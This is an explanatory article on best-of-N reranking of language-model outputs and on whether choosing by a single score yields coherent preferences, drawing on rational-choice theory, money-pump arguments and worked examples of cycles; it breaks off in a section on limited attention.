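# Best-of-N reranking and where the coherence of its choices comes from

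## What is best-of-N reranking, and what counts as a coherent choice?

Best-of-N reranking is a way of getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes several answers to the same request, a second model or program scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Researchers also call it best-of-N sampling, rejection sampling or sample-and-rank. AI laboratories use it to raise their results on mathematics and programming tests, and researchers often use it as a baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

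Best-of-N reranking also bears on an old question about rational choice, namely what makes a set of choices consistent. The model that writes the answers may contradict itself from one attempt to the next, but the reranker always picks the answer with the highest score. Scores are numbers, so if one answer outscores a second and the second outscores a third, the first outscores the third. Whether this ordering makes the reranker's choices consistent depends on how the scorer produces its scores and on what "consistent" means.

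### From request to answer

Given a request x, a language model called the generator independently writes N answers, which form the candidate set. The generator must write with some randomness, because otherwise the answers would all be identical. The scorer gives each candidate y a number r(x, y), and the selection rule returns the candidate with the largest number. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the rule as k* = argmax r(x, y_k), where k runs over the N candidates and the system returns candidate k*. The generator, scorer and selection rule together form the composite system, which is what the user interacts with.

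Suppose someone asks whether to repair a ten-year-old car or replace it, and N is 4.

| Candidate | Advice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Repair the car | 0.7 |
| B | Sell it and buy a newer used one | 1.1 |
| C | Repair it if the bill comes to less than half the car's value | 2.0 |
| D | Lease a new car | −0.4 |

The system returns C. The user never learns that the same generator also produced a recommendation to sell. If the generator had not happened to produce C, the user would have read B.

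So the composite system is still random, but less so than the generator. In a toy case from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two possible answers, one good and one bad, and writes each half the time. Best-of-N returns the bad answer only when all N draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2^N, or 1/16 for four draws.

### What gives the score

One common scorer is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to give an answer a single numerical score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one at OpenAI to improve summaries of Reddit posts. They showed people pairs of summaries, asked which was better, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. They then modified a language model to output one number instead of a next word, and trained it to predict the human choices. They used the reward model mainly for reinforcement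 learning, which changes the generator. In an appendix, they treated best-of-N as a simpler alternative that does not.

Getting from "people preferred this one" to a number takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

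Equal scores give a probability of one half. In the car example, C leads B by 0.9, so the model predicts that people would prefer C to B about 71% of the time. C leads D by 2.4, which gives about 92%. Training starts from the choices people actually made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer).

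*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons of this kind determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. (Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.) Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Doubling all four scores in the table would change the predicted percentages a good deal, but C would still win. Best-of-N also discards the variation in people's choices. C wins every time the scorer gives these four answers these scores, although the same model predicts that people would pick B over C in 29% of comparisons. Real labellers do vary like this. When the researchers on the summarisation project compared the same pairs, they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

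A year later, OpenAI used the method more heavily in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained GPT-3 to search the web and write long answers with references, then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the same model's answers without reranking 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Nakano and colleagues suggested that making many attempts may simply help, and that because the web is unpredictable, the system gains from visiting more pages and judging them with hindsight.

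In mathematics, the scorer is usually a verifier, which estimates whether a solution is right, because correctness matters more than human taste. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the generator wrote 100 new solutions and the system returned the one with the highest probability. This improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. Cobbe and colleagues credited earlier work by Nichols and colleagues, who used sample-and-rank for collaborative storytelling in 2020 and trained on workers' preferences.

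Even this verifier does not quite measure whether a solution's reasoning is sound, because its training data counts solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning as correct. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that the verifier often relies on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the work.

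The newest kind of scorer is a language model instructed to act as a judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a generative reward model. The judge writes a critique, sometimes against an explicit list of criteria, and a program extracts the score from the text. The same model can generate the responses and judge them. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro sampled many responses and checked them itself, which was enough for it to outperform OpenAI's o1-Preview on popular reasoning benchmarks.

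A judge whose output is partly random can score the same answer differently each time, so engineers often average several scores. In a proof-writing system from *Reasoning Cache* (2026), the model checks each solution several times, giving it 0 for major errors, 0.5 for minor ones or 1 if it finds none, and the mean becomes the solution's score. The coding agent in *SWE-Master* (2026) similarly scores each candidate using three simulated test runs, and breaks ties at random. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) gives each candidate one score that combines hard checks, which every answer must pass, with a weighted mix of softer ones. A separate model chooses the softer checks and their weights for each task, so what the score measures varies by task.

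### One at a time, in pairs, or all together

The number of answers a scorer takes at once matters at least as much as the kind of scorer. A pointwise scorer takes the request and one answer and returns a number, as most reward models and verifiers do. A pairwise scorer takes two answers and picks the better one. Finding a winner among many candidates then requires a further procedure, such as the tournament-style judging that *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) lists among current methods. A knockout among 64 candidates needs 63 comparisons, while comparing every pair needs 2,016.

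In listwise scoring, the judge sees all the candidates at once. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the judge the role of a senior mathematician and shows it all the candidate solutions. The judge returns the index of the best one without scoring each solution separately. Some methods are hybrids. The verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) processes all the candidates jointly before estimating which are correct. It was better calibrated and picked better answers than verifiers that scored each solution in isolation.

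Only the pointwise format has a consistent ordering built in. A pairwise judge can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and experiments have found judges that do. A listwise judge may reverse the order of two answers when a third is added.

### Where the method is in use

Laboratories mention best-of-N mostly in notes to their benchmark results. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using computation equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. It distinguishes this from majority voting, which returns the most common answer and needs no scorer, and from asking a second copy of Claude to check the work. Customers could not use any of these methods at the time because the deployed model did not include parallel sampling.

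Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, published later in 2025, gave a fuller recipe. For its "high compute" results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. Claude Opus 4 rose from 72.5% to 79.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%. The same selection method was used for extra results on three other benchmarks, according to the fine print quoted in *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter. The article called the presentation arguably misleading because users could not get the version that earned those scores. The complaint is fair, and it also matters for coherence, because a published score may describe the generator combined with a selection step, while customers use the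 generator alone.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained one model to both write and verify proofs. With extra computation at answer time, the model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The *Reasoning Cache* system adapts DeepSeek's procedure. It keeps a pool of solutions, repeatedly refines the best ones using their harshest reviews, and then returns the one with the highest score.

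By November 2026, each candidate could be the work of a whole team of AI agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), several small teams work on a problem separately and a verifier keeps the best solution. At equal cost, teams built on a model with 27 billion parameters beat OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. The explanation is statistical and applies to best-of-N generally. The expected best score among several samples equals the average score of one sample plus a bonus that comes from the spread between samples and grows with their number. A generator whose answers vary in quality is therefore well suited to best-of-N, even though that variation makes it unreliable on its own.

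### Four conditions on a coherent choice

Philosophers and economists have several separate things in mind when they call preferences coherent, and a reranking system can satisfy some while failing others.

Completeness requires that, of any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of what rationality requires of preferences, gives the example of someone who can't compare an apple and an orange. This differs from indifference, because someone exactly indifferent between the two would prefer the orange once a coin was taped to it, while someone who can't compare them might still be unable to. A scorer that gives every answer a number always satisfies completeness. It might score a blunt answer 1.31 and a tactful one 1.29, whether or not the people who trained it had a settled view about bluntness and tact.

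Transitivity requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C. The same study gives an example of how an ordinary person might violate it. You like your coffee sweet, but you prefer less sugar when you can't taste the difference. You can't tell one lump from two, or two from three, but you can tell one from three. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a cycle even though each preference makes sense alone.

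Menu independence requires that your ranking of two options not depend on what else is on offer. A diner who picks soup over salad, then switches to salad on learning that there is also pasta, violates it. Some apparent violations are reasonable, though. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers someone who prefers staying home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but who would choose mountaineering over staying home because staying home would be cowardly when mountaineering is the only alternative. The suggested explanation is that this person cares about cowardice and not about the menu itself, so "staying home" names two different outcomes. A scorer might also have good reason to take the other options into account. If eleven of twelve solutions to a sum arrive at 42, those eleven are evidence about the twelfth, which is presumably part of why the joint verifier did better than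 verifiers that see one solution at a time.

Wording invariance requires that the ranking stay the same when the phrasing changes but the meaning doesn't. A shopper who chooses mince over chicken when the mince is labelled "90% lean", but chicken over mince when the label reads "10% fat", fails the test. For a scorer, the phrasing of the request or the answers can vary, and either change might affect the scores. A scorer that fails menu independence or wording invariance is context-dependent, meaning it may produce an orderly ranking each time but still rank the same things differently from one occasion to the next.

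The classic argument that circular preferences are irrational is the money pump. In the version that opens *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean in 1955 has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. You hold the first but prefer the third because it pays much more, so you give the dean $20 to swap. You prefer the second to the third because it has more prestige for slightly less pay, so you give him another $20. You prefer the first to the second for the same reason, and a third $20 puts you back where you started, $60 poorer, and the cycle can repeat. One objection is that someone who foresaw the whole sequence would stop after the first swap, but rearranging the offers exploits even that person. The dean first asks for a small payment to leave you with the full professorship. If you refuse, he will offer to exchange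 it for the associate post, and if you refuse that too, for the assistant post. You know you would accept the last offer, so the second is really a choice between associate and assistant, and you would take associate. The first is then a choice between associate and full professor minus a small fee, and you prefer the latter. You therefore pay for something you could have kept for free, even though you know what offers would follow. A reranking system has no money to lose, but it can waste computation, because a program that keeps replacing its current answer with whichever one a circular judge prefers could run forever.

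Language models are also inconsistent in simpler ways. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. A scorer that chooses among such a model's answers will reject many of its inconsistent answers, but the model itself doesn't change. It will still tell one car owner to repair and another, with the same car and the same bill, to sell, and the scorer can rank only the answers it receives. This leaves open the question of what exactly has become consistent.

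## What does choosing by a single score guarantee?

A system that always returns the answer with the highest score makes complete, transitive and menu-independent choices. For a given request, a function r gives every possible answer a real-number score, and the system ranks A at least as high as B when r(A) ≥ r(B). The ranking is complete because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. It is transitive because if r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(B) ≥ r(C), then r(A) ≥ r(C). It is menu-independent because comparing A with B uses only r(A) and r(B), so no third answer can affect the result.

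The system's choices follow this order. If it has a fixed rule for ties, it can't return A from one candidate set and B from another when both sets contain A and B. That would require r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(B) ≥ r(A), so the scores would be equal, and the tie rule would pick the same candidate both times. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

A chooser that uses a fixed score never reverses itself, and for a finite stock of answers the converse also holds. If a chooser picks one answer from every possible candidate set and never reverses itself, some fixed score reproduces all its choices. Such a chooser can't take A over B, B over C and C over A, because whichever it took from all three together would reverse one of those choices. Its choices therefore rank the answers from worst to best, and numbering the answers in that order gives the score.

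None of this says anything about quality. A scorer that counted the letter "e" in each answer would pass.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes a fixed reward function r and a fixed request x. If a laboratory retrains its reward model on Tuesday, Monday's choices may conflict with Wednesday's, even though each day's choices are consistent among themselves. A reward model computes r(x, y), so each request x has its own ranking, and the proof doesn't connect the ranking for "Should I repair my car?" with the one for "Is my car worth repairing?"

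The scores must also be free of noise. In the car example, selling scored 1.1 and repairing 0.7. Suppose a judge's scores are normally distributed around those values with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge would then put repairing ahead about 29% of the time. Averaging 16 independent scores for each answer would cut that to about 1%, but it wouldn't restore the guarantee.

Ties matter because coarse scores produce many of them. A proof checker that awards 0, 0.5 or 1 will often give several solutions the same top score. If the system breaks ties at random, as the coding agent in *SWE-Master* does, it can return different answers from the same tied pair each time. Returning whichever came first has the same problem, because the two answers can arrive in either order. To make the choice consistent, the tie-breaking rule has to rank the answers themselves, for instance alphabetically.

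Finally, the scorer must rate each answer independently of the other candidates. Otherwise, answer A may score higher than answer B in one candidate set and lower in another.

Even when all these conditions fail, the scores on any single occasion still form an orderly ranking, simply because they are numbers. The conditions are there to make one occasion agree with the next. (They don't make the output constant, since the generator still writes the candidates at random.)

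### Order without size

Best-of-N's choices depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or applying any other increasing transformation, leaves them unchanged. The table uses one such transformation, the hyperbolic tangent, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

| Candidate | Score | Squashed score |
|---|---|---|
| A: repair the car | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| B: sell it and buy a newer used one | 1.1 | 0.80 |
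| C: repair it if the bill is low enough | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| D: lease a new car | −0.4 | −0.38 |

The ranking is unchanged, with C still first. But in the original scores, C's lead over B is more than twice B's lead over A, while in the squashed scores it is smaller than B's lead over A. A system that only picks the top answer makes the same choice under both columns, so we can't infer from its choices which column describes how much better C is.

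Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that if a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, it need not predict how often people will prefer one to another, which is what Bradley-Terry training aims at. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer wins its comparison, and using the classifier's output as the score. Their requirement is stronger than best-of-N needs, because they want the order to be right even between answers to different requests. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same request, so its choices would stay the same even if each request's scores were put through a different increasing transformation.

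### Comparing answers to different requests

Bradley-Terry training fixes scores only up to a constant, and the constant can differ for each request. Take any function c(x) of the request alone and add it to every score. When people compare two answers to the same request, the model's prediction depends on

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

so c(x) cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on preferences without a separate reward model, puts reward functions that differ in this way into a single equivalence class. The training data fit every member of the class equally well. If the best advice about the car scores 2.0 and the best answer to a medical question scores 0.3, the comparisons alone give no reason to think the car advice is the better answer.

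The constant doesn't affect plain best-of-N, but it does affect systems that decline to answer when the best score falls below a threshold, or that draw extra samples when the best score so far is low.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how arbitrary the constants are in real reward models. They took 378 requests, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, put all the answers in one pool and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. With six different reward models, the kept answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated answers to the same request. This doesn't change any best-of-N choice, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the kept answers and lowered their average rating for all six models,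 by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

So the constants carried information about quality, even though Bradley-Terry training doesn't require them to. The two largest losses came from models trained on pairwise preferences. The constants are probably informative because one network scores every request, and what it learns to reward in one request carries over to similar ones. But as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, if people only compare poems with poems and code with code, those comparisons give no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code.

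A model that is better at ranking answers within a request can also be worse at comparing answers across requests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched versions of a small model, with and without each request's average rating as a target. The version without it was slightly better at ranking two answers to the same request (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the pool it selected was rated 0.118 points lower. That version would be the reasonable choice for best-of-N, even though it is the worse model for filtering a dataset.

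One remedy is to ask people to compare answers to different requests. If someone compares an answer about cars with one about medicine, the two constants no longer cancel, and enough such judgments fix the difference between them. Sun and colleagues propose collecting these comparisons, though mainly to improve accuracy. People make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality, and the paper proves that, under fairly general assumptions, answers to different requests differ more on average than answers to the same request. In one worked case, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly, and a tenfold increase in the variance of the answers' quality raises that to 84%. But the proof assumes that people can make the comparison. It's not obvious what it means for a sonnet to be better than a sorting program, or whether the annotator should judge how well each one meets its request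 or how much it is worth to the person who asked.

Even with the constants settled, a system also needs a way to compare the importance of improvements on different requests. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example with two models and three requests. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one request, which is worth 100 units. Model B is slightly better on the other two, by 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far more valuable. They prove that no training method that uses only which answer won can always find the most preferred model. Bradley-Terry training estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. But people would almost always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost always choose one without dangerous advice, so the two improvements look equally important.

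They propose asking people how much they would pay for the better answer. They gathered more than 25,000 such judgments, and labelers needed only about 6–10% more time than for a plain choice. In one example, replacing a meaningless error code with a real explanation of data structures was valued at 6.34, while a more formal definition of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices, though some improvement is expected when a model is trained on the same kind of data it has to predict. The judgments still compare two answers to the same request, so they do not determine c(x). But they give differences between answers a common unit, which is enough to decide which improvements to make when every request will get an answer anyway.

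### From a ranking to expected utility

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, requires more than a ranking. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, and the rational choice is the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose someone can choose between advice B for certain and a coin toss between C and A. On the original scores in the table, the coin toss averages 1.35 and beats B's 1.1. On the squashed scores, it averages 0.78 and loses to B's 0.80. The two columns therefore lead to different choices here, even though they always lead to the same best-of-N choice. A best-of-N ranking can't determine which column is right, although percentile rank, discussed later, supplies a magnitude of its own.

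The theory gets its numbers from two further axioms. Continuity rules out preferences under which no chance of a gain, however high, could justify even the smallest risk of a loss. Under independence, mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which one you prefer. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example of someone who violates independence. Offered $1 million for certain or a coin toss for $3 million, you take the certain million because the toss might leave you with nothing. You then choose between a two-in-three chance of $1 million and a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Since either could now leave you with nothing, you go for the larger prize. The second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options, so independence requires the same preference in both cases.

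Nothing built into a scorer of texts requires it to score a gamble between the gamble's possible outcomes. It could give selling a car 1.1, repairing it 0.7, and "toss a coin between selling and repairing" −2. If the scores were expected utilities, the coin toss would have to score between 0.7 and 1.1. There may be a good reason to give coin tosses a low score as advice, but then the score isn't an expected utility over what happens to the car.

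### Do coherence theorems close the gap?

Some writers on AI safety have argued that capable systems will end up maximising expected utility whatever their designers intended. They rely on what they call coherence theorems, which supposedly show that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Capable agents won't choose dominated strategies, the argument goes, so they will be expected-utility maximisers.

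Sceptics reply that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the one most often cited, establishes that an expected-utility function represents preferences if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding domination with maximising expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. The remaining candidates, money-pump arguments, need assumptions that a sceptic can reject.

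Sceptics object most strongly to completeness. Suppose you can't compare a blunt answer with a tactful one, and still can't when a typo is added to the blunt one. You might swap the blunt answer for the tactful one, then swap the tactful one for the blunt answer with the typo, which is worse than the answer you started with. But you don't have to make the second swap. You can adopt a policy of never accepting an option worse than one you have already turned down. This policy prevents such losses without ever making you act against a preference, provided that your strict preferences are transitive, you know what offers are coming and you can reason backwards from them.

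(Philosophers often use small changes like the typo to test whether someone's preferences are incomplete. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out when such tests succeed, and conclude that they need not reveal any problem for rational choice.)

One reply to the sceptical view is to build the missing theorem by using money pumps to establish completeness and transitivity, then applying the complete class theorem. This works only if the money pump for completeness works, which is the point in dispute. Another reply is that decision theory concerns behaviour, and that an agent with incomplete preferences and a good memory behaves as if it had ranked everything. But its choices can depend on what it has already turned down. An agent that has turned down the clean blunt answer will refuse the one with the typo, while the same agent without that history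 might accept it, and no fixed score for the two remaining answers reproduces both choices. A more modest reply is that such an agent is almost a maximiser. That may be true if it has a single gap in its preferences, but an agent can have any number of gaps, and with many it may behave quite differently.

Johan Gustafsson, the philosopher who wrote *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that the simple pump forces nobody to lose, and builds a stronger one. You hold an apple, which you can't compare with an orange, and a penny either way doesn't settle the matter. A trader will make up to four offers, and you know them all in advance:

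1. Keep the apple, pay one penny, and the trading stops.
2. If you refuse, keep the apple, pay two pennies, and the trading stops.
3. If you refuse again, swap the apple for the orange.
4. If you refuse that too, swap the apple for the orange and pay a penny, or keep the apple for nothing.

We can work backwards from the last offer, where you might pay a penny for the orange because you can't compare the orange minus a penny with the apple. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving you with the orange minus a penny, with no chance of anything you prefer to the orange, so if you're cautious, you take the orange. The second offer is then a choice between the orange and the apple minus two pennies, and you might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving you with the apple minus two pennies, with no chance of anything you prefer to the apple minus one. So you pay the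 penny, although you could have kept the apple for free by refusing every offer.

The weak point is the rule of caution. You could refuse all four offers, so a sceptic will ask why you should pay to avoid a mistake that you are free not to make. Gustafsson answers that a choice should depend only on the options still open. By the time you reach the last offer, you can no longer take the plain orange, and it would be odd to let that option influence you. He concedes that following an earlier plan at that point need not go against your preferences, but he claims that abandoning it would not be irrational.

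That claim could be true without helping the argument about AI. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas the safety argument depends on a prediction about what capable systems will do, and a system could follow the protective policy whether or not rationality requires it. The disagreement also affects other axioms, because his arguments for full transitivity and for the version of independence used in expected-utility theory rely on completeness, though his money pump against cycles doesn't. For continuity, he offers only something close to a money pump, in which the victim pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of a gain.

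A pointwise scorer gives every answer a number, so it can rank any two answers however the dispute about completeness is resolved. It also needs no record of the answers it rejected. But the dispute does block the further inference from an absence of cycles to an expected-utility maximiser.

### Can a score fit any behaviour at all?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has raised a different objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function distinguishes outcomes finely enough. If a function assigns 1 to the exact history that an agent brings about and 0 to every other history, the agent maximises it perfectly. Even the professor who pays the dean $60 to end up with the original contract can be maximising utility, if "the full professorship, after three swaps" counts as a different outcome from "the full professorship". On this view, we can predict nothing about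 what an agent will do next from knowing only that it maximises some utility function.

The objection works against any claim that doesn't specify what the utility function may depend on, but not against the proof at the start of this section, which requires the score to depend only on the answer. With four possible answers, there are 11 candidate sets containing at least two of them, and 20,736 ways to pick one answer from each set. A score that may change with the candidate set can reproduce all 20,736, while a score that depends only on the answer can reproduce just 24, one for each way of ranking the four answers. The guarantee therefore excludes more than 99.8% of possible choice patterns, but it still allows absurd ones like the ranking by letter count.

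Gustafsson answers the same objection to money pumps with a rule that treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires you to be indifferent between them. As he acknowledges, applying the rule takes a judgment about what it is reasonable to care about, which logic alone can't provide. For reranking, the rule is stricter than the proof's conditions. The proof treats every string of words as a separate answer, so a scorer may give "Repair the car" 0.7 and "Get the car repaired" 1.5 without breaking any of those conditions. If no one could reasonably care which of those sentences they read, the rule counts them as one outcome, which then has two scores. If selling the car scores 1.1, the scorer ranks repairing it both below and above selling it.

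## Can a consistent scorer still give an inconsistent system?

Yes, because a fixed score only determines which of the available candidates wins, and the generator samples those candidates at random. When the same questions are put to the system many times, the answer frequencies can form a cycle, with A usually chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, even if the scorer's ranking is perfectly consistent.

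### A cycle from a perfect ranking

Suppose someone asks for a city to visit at the weekend, and the only possible answers are Ghent, Lisbon and Paris. The scorer always ranks Ghent above Lisbon and Lisbon above Paris. The generator produces the lower-ranked cities more often, with relative weights of 1 for Ghent, 2 for Lisbon and 4 for Paris. The system draws two answers (N = 2) and returns the one with the higher score.

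If the user rules out one city, the generator divides its answers between the other two in the same proportions as before. With Ghent and Lisbon left, the generator produces Lisbon two-thirds of the time. The system returns Lisbon only if both draws are Lisbon, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9, so it returns Ghent with probability 5/9. The same calculation gives Lisbon a 5/9 chance against Paris. But with Ghent and Paris left, the generator produces Paris four times in five, so both draws are Paris, and the system returns Paris, with probability (4/5)² = 16/25.

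| Cities allowed | Higher score | Proposals naming the lower-scoring city | System's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent, Lisbon | Ghent | 2/3 | Ghent (56%) |
| Lisbon, Paris | Lisbon | 2/3 | Lisbon (56%) |
| Ghent, Paris | Ghent | 4/5 | Paris (64%) |

The system usually picks Ghent over Lisbon, Lisbon over Paris, and Paris over Ghent. It returns Paris only when Ghent is not in the candidate set, so the transitivity proof still holds on every occasion.

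The frequencies also depend on which cities are allowed. With all three allowed, the system returns Lisbon 20 times in 49, Paris 16 times and Ghent 13 times. It returns Ghent more often than Lisbon when those are the only two options, but less often once Paris is allowed. This happens because Lisbon wins against Ghent alone only if both draws are Lisbon, whereas with Paris allowed it also wins when the other draw is Paris.

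The combined system violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if you choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, you also choose A over C at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that this is ordinary transitivity if we count whatever someone chooses at least half the time as what they prefer. The generator alone satisfies this condition because it chooses the city with the larger weight more than half the time, which gives the order Paris, Lisbon, Ghent. The scorer alone also satisfies it, with the opposite order.

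*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested Meta's Llama models against weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture standard, which allows each choice to come from a different, randomly picked ranking as long as every ranking is transitive. Neither standard implies the other, and the models violated the mixture standard more often. Llama 3 8B Instruct violated one or the other in 7 of 11 instances. An outside tester who applied weak stochastic transitivity to the travel system would record a failure and might wrongly conclude that its scorer had circular preferences. The travel system would meet the mixture standard. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so under that standard the three probabilities can add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 1.75.

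### How lopsided must the proposals be?

If the lower-scoring of two answers makes up a share q of the proposals, the system returns it only when all N draws produce it, which has probability q^N. It therefore wins a majority when q^N is above 1/2. Write w for the ratio of its weight to the better answer's weight, so that q = w/(1 + w). Rearranging gives the condition

w > 1 / (2^(1/N) − 1).

| N | Ratio the worse answer must exceed to win a majority |
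|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 5.29 |
| 16 | 22.6 |
| 64 | 91.8 |

In the travel example, Lisbon's ratio to Ghent is 2, which is below the threshold, and Paris's ratio to Ghent is 4, which is above it. In general, three answers with weights 1, k and k² (from best to worst) produce a cycle whenever k is below the threshold and k² is above it. For any finite N of 2 or more, the threshold is greater than 1, so such a k always exists and cycles are possible, although larger values of N require more lopsided proposals. At N = 1 there is no selection, and no cycle is possible.

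If a generator gives every answer some chance, enough draws will remove the cycle. The travel system follows the generator's order at N = 1, cycles at N = 2 and N = 3, and follows the scorer's order from N = 4 onwards. Pairs with more lopsided proposals need more draws to switch to the scorer's order. The two pairs with a ratio of 2 switch at N = 2, but Ghent and Paris, with a ratio of 4, switch only at N = 4, which causes the cycle.

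With more lopsided proposals, the cycle occurs over a wider range of N and can be much stronger. If the weights are 1, 10 and 100, the system cycles at every N from 8 to 69. At N = 16, Ghent beats Lisbon 78% of the time, Lisbon beats Paris 78% of the time, and Paris beats Ghent 85% of the time. Those probabilities add up to 2.42, so this system fails the mixture standard as well. If a user asked about each pair once, the three answers would form a circle 53% of the time. Without reranking by the perfectly consistent scorer, this would happen less than 2% of the time, because the generator nearly always names the city with the larger weight.

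It seems plausible that real generators are 10 or 100 times more likely to give a stock answer than an unusual one. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined 1.1 million poems by 16 language models and found that the models rely heavily on a small stock of words, opening phrases and rhyming pairs, with a long tail of rarer material. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) likewise describes models collapsing towards a narrow set of high-probability responses.

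A cycle also requires the generator to give more weight to answers that the scorer ranks low. There is no cycle if the generator's weights follow the scorer's ranking, because the higher-ranked answer in every pair is then chosen most of the time. The two are most likely to differ on requests where the generator's usual answer is poor. Those are also the requests where reranking can help most, so cycles can occur in cases that matter.

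### What if the proportions shift?

The calculation assumed that ruling out one city leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged. This is Luce's choice axiom, from choice theory, and language models often violate it. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) had models sort texts into categories and measured how adding a third label changed the odds between the right label and its strongest rival. In a model that scored each label separately and then rescaled the scores, the odds barely changed. In a small Qwen model with all the labels in its prompt, one extra label typically changed the odds by a factor of two to three.

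A generator that has the user's restriction in its prompt is more like the Qwen model. In the travel example, changing the odds by a factor of about 1.2 would let Lisbon beat Ghent, and a factor of about 1.7 would let Ghent beat Paris. So a real generator might well break this cycle. It might also create others, since a generator whose proportions shift with the options can cycle without a scorer. The assumption is useful because it keeps the generator's order consistent, so only selection can cause the cycle.

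Engineers could also leave the restriction out of the prompt and discard any disallowed cities afterwards. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, that removes the cycle at N = 2, but one appears at N = 4. Out of 2,401 equally likely outcomes, Ghent beats Lisbon by 1,105 to 1,040, Lisbon beats Paris by 1,776 to 624, and Paris beats Ghent by 1,280 to 1,105. (In the remaining outcomes, no allowed city turns up.)

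### Shoppers who overlook things

Economic models of limited attention describe a closely related problem. A shopper with clear preferences may still buy a worse laptop because she never noticed the one she would like most. The laptops she does notice form her consideration set, which plays the same role as the candidate set in reranking.

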